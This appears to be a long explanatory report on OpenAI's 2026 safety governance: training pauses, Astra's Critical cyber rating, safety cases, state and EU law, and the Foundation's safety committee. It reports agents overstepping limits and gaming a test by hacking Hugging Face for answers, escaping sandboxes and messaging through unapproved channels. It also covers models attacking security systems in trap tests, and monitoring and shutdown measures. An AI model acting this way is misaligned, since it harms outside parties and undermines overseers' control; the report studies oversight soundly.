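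OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. It also voluntarily told the White House about the delay, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. Under the new rules, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Monitoring added about 20% to the computation needed to run the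 models it covered.

OpenAI paused training in July, after the disclosure about Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) linked the pause to the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop at the Critical threshold. But OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra only on the night of August 6, so that finding cannot have started the pause. It more plausibly explains why OpenAI restricted work on Astra afterwards and kept the largest run on hold.

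OpenAI restarted that run on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level, and judged the safeguards good enough for release. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a working attack that took over the computer.

There was substantial evidence for the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Still, Astra failed to refuse about one in twelve of the trick requests, leaving OpenAI's other filters to stop them, and good behaviour in a trap is weaker evidence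 if the model can recognise the trap. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers early access to the most advanced hacking abilities. It also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising. The Preparedness Framework contained no safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI had planned to write them before any model reached that level. So within three weeks of its first warning about Astra, the company devised a standard, judged that its safeguards met the standard, and restarted its largest run. The framework slowed OpenAI down, at some expense, but no outside regulator had to approve the restart.

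### The September pause

Four weeks after that restart, OpenAI paused again, this time over what agents had done rather than over a capability threshold. The pause followed an agent's escape from a training environment and came hours after OpenAI disclosed on September 25 that it was reviewing incidents on US government websites. In one of them, Condon reports, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. OpenAI expected to have to pause again in future. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it would again decide for itself when it was confident enough.

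By October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had resumed frontier training. It had moved training into offline environments and had its strongest models look for ways out. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. It is reassuring that OpenAI ran this test, but much less so that the models found so many weaknesses.

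OpenAI's later post *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, and that a shutdown order stops a research model's output within 35 seconds. The automatic stop is an improvement on the spring and summer, when staff saw warning signs and let the tests continue, but it works only if the monitors detect the internet access.

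### Safety cases for training

Three days after the September disclosure, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for deciding whether a training run should go ahead. It called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as organised arguments, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

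A safety case requires a company to argue that proceeding is safe before it proceeds, whereas a threshold rule usually lets it proceed until a test suggests danger. For example, a team might claim that a model cannot reach the internet during training, and support the claim with the design of the network, the results of attempted break-outs and evidence that the alarms work. If someone then discovered a new way out, the argument would fail and the run would have to stop.

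The guidelines would have teams cover alignment training, containment and monitoring in this way. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how OpenAI planned to check the safety case. Someone other than its writer would look for flaws and prepare a dissenting report, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time, training would pause automatically. The Safety and Security Committee could read the safety case, and auditors would get enough access to check its claims.

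Individual vetoes are a good idea, because one worried reviewer does not have to persuade a majority. But the reviewers are all OpenAI executives, and a chief executive who disliked a veto could replace the person who cast it. The guidelines were also still provisional, as OpenAI was putting them into practice internally while working on a framework to make them formal rules.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases can control the speed of AI development, even when outside auditors judge them. He mainly discusses requiring a company to make its case before deploying a model. He argues that this may be too late to start slowing down, and that thieves could steal dangerous research from a company that never released anything. His other main objection is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case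 that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to approve models, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' endorsement.

OpenAI's guidelines partly address the point about timing, since they apply to training, but they do not address the second point. A team can test whether a network leaks, but it cannot yet show with similar confidence that a model has no hidden aims. For now, safety cases are probably most useful for containment and for making a team write down assumptions that others can challenge.

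### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the research threshold

Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. They escalated high-risk cases to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have the right to elect most of the board. The board had to approve any changes to the policy, after consultation with the trust.

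Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework spreads the decision more widely. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company's response plan goes for approval to bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. That wording does not specify which council makes the final decision. All three are internal, and Google can amend the framework without asking anyone outside the company. Anthropic consults its trustees, who are not company executives, about amendments to its own rules, but this does not give them a veto.

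The power to amend safety rules can matter more than the power to apply them. Axios noted in August that Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its safeguards. Anthropic dropped the general form of that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing for its stock market listing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold is met if a sufficient speed-up is either observed or expected. Anthropic based its finding on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

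Including expected progress in the rule is sensible, since a company that waited for proof might have little time left to prepare. But it also makes the trigger depend on a forecast that outsiders cannot check without internal data. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to write an "affirmative case" if it crossed a threshold for automated research, but did not require a halt for that alone. The case had to identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels.

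### What the law makes binding

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, has turned some of these voluntary rules into legal duties. The largest frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and publish material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the power to check their claims.

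OpenAI's framework for the purposes of SB 53 is its Frontier Governance Framework. California's attorney general could sue if OpenAI deployed a model whose remaining risk it had judged unacceptable. The promise to stop developing a Critical model appears only in the Preparedness Framework, so SB 53 probably would not require OpenAI to keep it. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so the attorney general might still have a case if OpenAI had made any.

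The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, so bad publicity and a public investigation are likely to be better deterrents. Critics have already claimed that OpenAI broke California's law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, creates similar duties for large developers. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's law sets a level of danger at which a company must stop training, so developers largely decide what their frameworks contain.

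The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Following the EU's voluntary code of practice is one way to show that they have done so. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for the company's compliance. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, and losing access to the European market could cost it far more.

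## The nonprofit that controls OpenAI

OpenAI's safety rules leave most judgements to its own staff and executives, who answer to the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that builds and sells the models. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of these directors but owns only about 26% of the company's stock, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. Employees and other investors own the rest, according to The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026).

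The Foundation controls OpenAI through a separate share class, Class N, which nobody else holds. Class N carries the sole right to appoint directors, so the Foundation could sell most of its ordinary shares and still choose the whole board. OpenAI's *Our structure* adds that the Foundation can replace directors "at any time".

### From a charity to a capped-profit company

Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money.

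The subsidiary capped investors' returns, and the cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. If AGI turned out to be extremely profitable, the public would get most of the money. The nonprofit's board also managed the subsidiary directly and kept the right to govern AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI.

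### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. The four were Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples.

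Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Three days later it offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. This made the staff's threat to resign credible because Microsoft had the computers and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. Many employees also stood to lose money, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman soon returned, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep his seat.

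The board failed mainly on the question of dependence, one of the four to ask of any check on a company. It had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not keep his colleagues from leaving or Microsoft from hiring them. The board also had trouble seeing what was going on at the company. Toner later said the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that it had followed a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. If the board did try to stop a dangerous model, employees might support it if it showed them evidence of danger. But a long halt could cost them just as much money as the dismissal could have, and a rival could just as easily offer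 them jobs.

### The October 2025 agreements

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The for-profit company would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder that funded work in areas such as health care and education. OpenAI changed its plan after pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In a May letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said that the nonprofit would "remain in control of the OpenAI enterprise".

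In October 2025, California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the revised plan in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out those made to California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises Delaware's similar Statement of No Objection.

The nonprofit kept control but lost the right to manage the business directly. It now chooses the people who manage the business and can veto a few of their decisions. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' profits. Not For Private Gain called the loss of management control a significant downgrade in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), but judged the outcome much better than OpenAI's first proposal.

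The most unusual commitment is that, on safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Suppose testing a model for two more months would cost OpenAI $3 billion in sales. The directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh that loss against the danger to the public and release the model, but OpenAI's directors have to ignore the lost sales. They could still release the model for a reason connected to the mission, such as helping hospitals secure their software.

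The mission's wording matters because the mission is broad enough to justify many different decisions. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. The memorandum preserves the mission as it stood in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Delaware's summary describes that mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI. A director who wanted to put safety first could therefore still cite the mission in support, though plainer wording would have made this easier.

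It is also unclear which decisions count as safety and security issues. The agreements cover everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee does, including halting a release, but they do not define the category further. People might disagree, for example, about whether building a much larger data centre is a safety decision or an ordinary business one. Not For Private Gain criticised the duty for not explicitly covering lobbying, where commercial interests can also conflict with the mission.

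The memorandum also requires the PBC to publish the 2018 Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. This helps explain why the promise to assist a rival close to AGI is still on OpenAI's website. But the PBC's certificate of incorporation does not contain the promise, and Not For Private Gain argues that the promise could legally bind the company only if it did.

For some decisions the PBC needs the Foundation's written consent, and for some the Foundation must first give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice:

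| Decision | Foundation's consent | 21 days' notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the PBC's mission | Required | Required |
| Selling the company | Required | Required if control changes |
| Selling material assets | Required | Not listed |
| Creating new shares that vote on directors | Required, with exceptions for one existing class | Required if a charter amendment ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors |
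| Issuing more Class N shares | Required | Not listed |
| Amending the charter to the detriment of Class N | Required if the harm is disproportionate | Required if the loss of rights is material |
| Amending the corporate governance guidelines | Required | Not listed |
| Moving either headquarters out of California | Not listed | Required |

These consents protect the Foundation's position well. Without them, the PBC could create another class of shares with enough votes to override the Class N shares. But the table doesn't cover most business decisions. The Foundation has no specific veto over a new product, a chip contract or the size of the next training run, unless the decision counts as a safety matter. If it disagrees with an ordinary decision, it has to persuade the PBC's directors or replace them.

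### Who can enforce the agreements

The 21-day notice period gives California's attorney general time to respond but no power to veto. During that period, the attorney general can ask for more information and hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The notice does not count as filed until it includes every material fact. An attorney general who still objected would have to go to court, which under the memorandum means the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines, and it can be ended only with the written consent of both sides.

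The attorneys general can also use their ordinary powers over charities. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Not For Private Gain argues that either state could step in if the Foundation's directors kept PBC directors who were undermining the mission, or allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. This is an advantage over an ordinary PBC, where only shareholders can enforce the duty to the public. But an attorney general would have to be willing to bring the case, and would have to show that the directors breached their duty rather than made a poor decision.

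California has already sued OpenAI once, on other grounds, as ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that July's attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported.

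The state is suing both the Foundation and the PBC, so it is seeking to hold the nonprofit responsible too. But the suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business, probably in part because unfair competition law carries civil penalties and the memorandum does not. The case may change how OpenAI tests its models more than the memorandum has, but it may not settle what the mission-only duty requires.

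Musk tried to enforce the charitable mission as a private citizen. He had helped found OpenAI and given it tens of millions of dollars. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, accusing them of abandoning its charitable purpose. *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in a federal court in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. In May the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted the finding. The restructuring therefore stood, but the verdict did not establish whether OpenAI had been faithful to its mission.

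Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain found this hard to reconcile with the agreements, which give the nonprofit the final say on safety. Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may have been speaking loosely rather than giving his view of its legal role. His description is still worrying, because the nonprofit is supposed to be able to overrule the company.

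### Two boards with mostly the same members

The Foundation's power to dismiss the PBC's directors is a much weaker check if the Foundation's own directors would have to dismiss themselves. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they can outvote the two who don't.

The first of the two is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The agreements required a second within a year, and in September 2026 the Foundation announced Paul Christiano (*Paul Christiano joins OpenAI Foundation Board*). He can observe the PBC's board but has no vote there. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the US government. He remains an adviser there and will recuse himself from all CAISI matters related to OpenAI.

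Christiano is about as well qualified as anyone for this role, and he has long taken the risk of catastrophe seriously. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreements, nevertheless concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not fulfilled its intent. Two months earlier, the company had appointed the chief executives of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are also OpenAI customers.

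One advantage of overlapping boards is that a director who attends the PBC's meetings knows far more about the company than an outsider who gets occasional briefings, and the 2023 board suffered from knowing too little. But the same director owes a duty only to the mission when serving on the nonprofit's board, and must balance the mission against investors' interests when serving on the PBC's. The agreements address this conflict by requiring annual training on the two sets of duties, given by the PBC's own compliance chief and outside lawyers, but the training seems unlikely to change much.

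Personal investments add to the problem. The *OpenAI Report Card* cites evidence from *Musk v. Altman* that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras, a chip company with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the restructuring. The contract may have been a good one for OpenAI, which needs enormous numbers of chips. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition EyesOnOpenAI asked California's attorney general to investigate it. Altman held a total of more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. The memorandum requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but the PBC's board decides for itself who qualifies.

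The Foundation's wealth gives it another reason to avoid hurting the company. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI stock and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. If it halted a model and the stock fell by 20%, it would lose about $28 billion, nearly 700 times what it gave away. The safety duty forbids directors to consider that loss, but they will still be aware of it.

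The Foundation's rights to more stock may discourage caution even more. It receives extra shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which requires average growth of almost 17% a year. Not For Private Gain warns that this encourages the nonprofit to favor speed. The reward is still some way off, and a large endowment could do a lot of good, but it seems unwise to pay an overseer more if the company it oversees grows quickly.

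### What critics say is missing

In September 2026, shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain reviewed how far OpenAI had kept its commitments. It found that the company had complied with several, including the Foundation's right to choose directors, but listed the mission-only duty as potentially breached because of the Hugging Face attack. That suspicion is plausible, but the attack alone does not prove a breach, because directors who consider only the mission can still fail to prevent an accident.

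The stronger criticism concerns the Foundation's staffing. The PBC must give the Foundation the people, models and research it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. This gives the Foundation excellent access on paper, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the PBC. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, largely for grantmaking, and still had no chief executive in September. Part-time directors without staff to help them oversee the company will mostly see what its executives choose to show them.

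OpenAI has defended the restructuring by arguing that it makes the nonprofit more capable. In its letter to California's attorney general, the company said a large shareholding would give the nonprofit money and technology to spread the benefits of AI. The Foundation came closer to answering the criticism of its oversight when it announced Christiano's appointment. It described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and argued that governance is stronger with people who will challenge prevailing assumptions. The appointment gave the Foundation the director it had been missing, but not the full-time staff its critics wanted.

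The PBC promised a fully public report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires. OpenAI had not published the first report by September 2026. Counting from the restructuring, it would be due in late October, but the memorandum sets no date and does not list what the report must contain. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include the contract behind the safety committee's powers and an account of how directors manage their two roles. A report without those details could satisfy the memorandum while telling the public very little about oversight.

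### Giving up control and going public

The Foundation can also give up its control by relinquishing its Class N shares, a decision the memorandum leaves to the Foundation's board. The Foundation keeps its right to appoint directors and its vetoes only while it holds those shares. If it gave them up, the PBC's other shareholders could eventually choose a new board and amend the mission without the Foundation's consent.

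California would probably hear of this beforehand. The memorandum requires notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, and surrendering the Class N shares, which carry the power to choose the board, looks like one. But the memorandum does not define the term or list a surrender of those shares separately. The Foundation's eleven directors, nine of whom sit on the board that would be freed from supervision, would also have to show that the decision served the charity. They would risk a lawsuit if they gave the shares away for nothing, but might not if they sold them for a very large sum. If investors would pay 5% more for OpenAI stock once the Foundation gave up control, the Foundation's ordinary shares would gain about $7 billion, and the directors could say that the money would fund medical research.

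A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 and sought a valuation above $1 trillion. OpenAI told staff in August that it was aiming to list by 2027, and in September Altman ruled out 2026, citing AI safety. If OpenAI sold new shares equal to a tenth of its existing stock, the Foundation's holding would fall from 26% to about 24%, but it would keep all its Class N rights.

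However, dilution makes it slightly easier for shareholders to remove PBC directors. Not For Private Gain explains that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If each share has one vote, the Foundation's opponents now need about 90% of the shares it does not own. They could not reach that without Microsoft, because the other shareholders together hold only about 47% of the company. After the sale of new shares, opponents would need about 87%. Since the Foundation would appoint the replacements, shareholders could punish a cautious director much more easily than they could take over the board.

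Listing would also make investors' reaction to any decision to delay a model visible in the share price, and it would make shareholder lawsuits easier, because the $2 million threshold would then apply. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive a listing. New investors could demand changes to either, and the agreements don't forbid the Foundation from accepting them.

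### Microsoft and the declaration of AGI

The old structure gave the nonprofit one more power over investors. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. The board could then withhold the technology from Microsoft, so OpenAI could have built AGI without selling it. This arrangement also gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration.

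The two companies changed these terms on the day of the restructuring. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Verification would end the share of revenue that OpenAI paid to Microsoft, although some payments would continue for longer. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless that access had already expired in 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* noted that these changes also helped free OpenAI to make deals with other partners.

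The panel protected a commercial contract by preventing OpenAI from calling an ordinary model AGI to avoid its payments, but it could not decide whether a real AGI was safe or stop either company from selling it. The nonprofit lost its special right to govern AGI and now has only the same powers over AGI as over any other model.

The panel held that role for only about six months. In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments would run until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The panel may still formally exist, but a declaration of AGI no longer affects the payments it was mainly there to protect. Without this change, the question of whether OpenAI had reached AGI could have come up soon, since Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call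 AGI by the end of the year.

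## The OpenAI committee that can halt a release

The OpenAI Foundation can keep an unsafe model off the market without dismissing a director. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a small group of the Foundation's directors, can hold back a model that OpenAI Group PBC wants to release. Most of what outsiders know about the committee comes from the California memorandum, a few company statements and the chair's court testimony.

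### From advice to approval

The committee started out much weaker. When OpenAI's board formed it in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors who led it, according to OpenAI (2024). As chief executive, he was therefore helping to review his own decisions. The other three directors were Bret Taylor, who chaired the committee, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

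That September the board turned the committee into an independent oversight body, without Altman or Taylor. The Decoder listed its members as D'Angelo, Seligman, the retired US Army general Paul Nakasone, and Zico Kolter, who became chair. Kolter runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

The board gave the committee its authority in a written consent dated September 15, 2024. That authority covers "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and the companies it controls in developing and deploying models. The California Attorney General quotes this phrase in the October 2025 memorandum, but OpenAI had not published the consent by September 2026.

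The restructuring left the committee inside the nonprofit and the models inside a separate company, so OpenAI agreed that the two organisations would sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If the contract works as the memorandum describes, the company needs the committee's approval for those actions. OpenAI has to give California's attorney general a copy of the contract and any material amendment, but it does not have to make them public.

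The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The thresholds in the Preparedness Framework cover only biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself. The committee could also stop, for example, a chatbot that is harmless in those three areas but tends to encourage delusions in lonely users. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only with threats to human existence.

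### What the members see and whom they depend on

The chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. As chair, Kolter may attend all meetings of that board and its committees but cannot vote. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about AI safety and security.

Kolter has a right to the board's papers, but the directors learn about the company mainly from its executives. If the executives don't tell the board about a problem, he won't find it in those papers. He could ask for more under the separate agreement on staff and resources, but he would have to know what to ask for. In its September 2024 announcement, OpenAI also promised the committee regular reports on the testing of current and future models and on monitoring after release. By then the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of o1.

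D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman vote on the company's board as well. They know the business better than outsiders would, but they share responsibility for the company whose decisions they review. D'Angelo also runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain.

If the company defied the committee, the Foundation could replace the company's directors and presumably sue under the contract. Either step would probably need the support of the Foundation's board, most of whose members also sit on the company's board. The Foundation can apparently change the committee's authority too, since the memorandum requires it to warn California of any material change but not to get the state's consent. So the committee has real power only while the rest of the Foundation's board supports it.

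### Two formal requests for delay

The best public evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" and had many other times asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

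The informal delays may matter as much as the formal ones. If a product team knows that the committee will ask awkward questions and that it can't launch until it has answered them, the team has a good reason to test properly from the start.

Not For Private Gain found the testimony encouraging but wanted to know when and why the committee had stepped in. Two extra days to finish a test and two extra months to fix a dangerous ability would both count as delays. The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's executives may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for delays they could easily accept. Holding back a flagship model for three months while a rival took OpenAI's customers would be a much harder test.

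Astra could have been such a test. Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models like Astra. OpenAI released Astra in early September, so the committee presumably did not object.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known incident to test the committee involved models that OpenAI was not about to release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal hacking test broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. OpenAI had left some safeguards off to measure what the models could do.

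That post and a longer technical report, which OpenAI published on the same day in August, show when the company's staff noticed something and what they decided:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent exchanging messages through an unapproved channel and reaching the internet without permission | Training continued |
| June 27 | An alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were using such a channel | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
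| July 5 | After an internal server crashed, staff found that someone or something had taken control of it at administrator level | OpenAI opened a security incident, took the server offline and tightened access |
| July 7 | No new finding | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests |
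| July 20 | Staff connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI informed Hugging Face |
| July 21 | No new finding | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. The advice not to stop the test came two weeks before the break-in, and the restart came four days before it. OpenAI calculates that if its current chain-of-thought monitors had been running, they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should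 have triggered a faster response. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing needed to investigate the attack likely cost between $4 million and $15 million. Pausing the test in June would probably have cost much less.

The information also did not reach some leaders within the company. The staff who responded on June 27 knew that agents were communicating through an unapproved channel, but eight days later the leaders handling the server crash did not know that the channel existed or understand why it mattered. It therefore seems unlikely that the news had reached a committee of part-time directors. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes.

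The committee did have a role afterwards. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was regularly briefing the committee on new restrictions and their effects. By July 24, AI executives were demanding more details, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review. OpenAI also planned to discuss the findings with the committee and with its internal Safety Advisory Group.

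The committee's view of those findings is less clear. In its August post, OpenAI promises clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but does not mention the committee. By mid-September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his view of its approach to safety, according to Сизов.

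Even a well-informed committee could not have prevented the attack by blocking a release. OpenAI never intended to release the research prototype behind most of the attack, and the company said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part.

The committee would have needed to use its broader authority over safety practices early. Part-time directors can't respond to every alarm at night, but they can insist on rules beforehand. They could, for example, require monitoring on every hacking test, forbid a restart after an escape until someone outside the testing team agrees, or require staff to report any escape to the chair within a day. Under that reporting rule, Kolter would have heard about the problem in late May, more than six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

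### Part-time members without known staff

Not For Private Gain found no sign of oversight staff at the Foundation and therefore expresses doubt that the committee can do its job. All of the committee's members are part-time directors, and several have demanding work elsewhere. Kolter runs his university department, D'Angelo runs Quora, and Nakasone founded a national security institute at Vanderbilt University, according to Inside Philanthropy's profiles of the Foundation's directors.

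Staff would help the committee's members because there is too much evidence for them to read themselves. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A director who read one every ten seconds would need nearly five 40-hour weeks to finish. In practice the members have to rely on a summary, and without their own staff they have to get it from the company.

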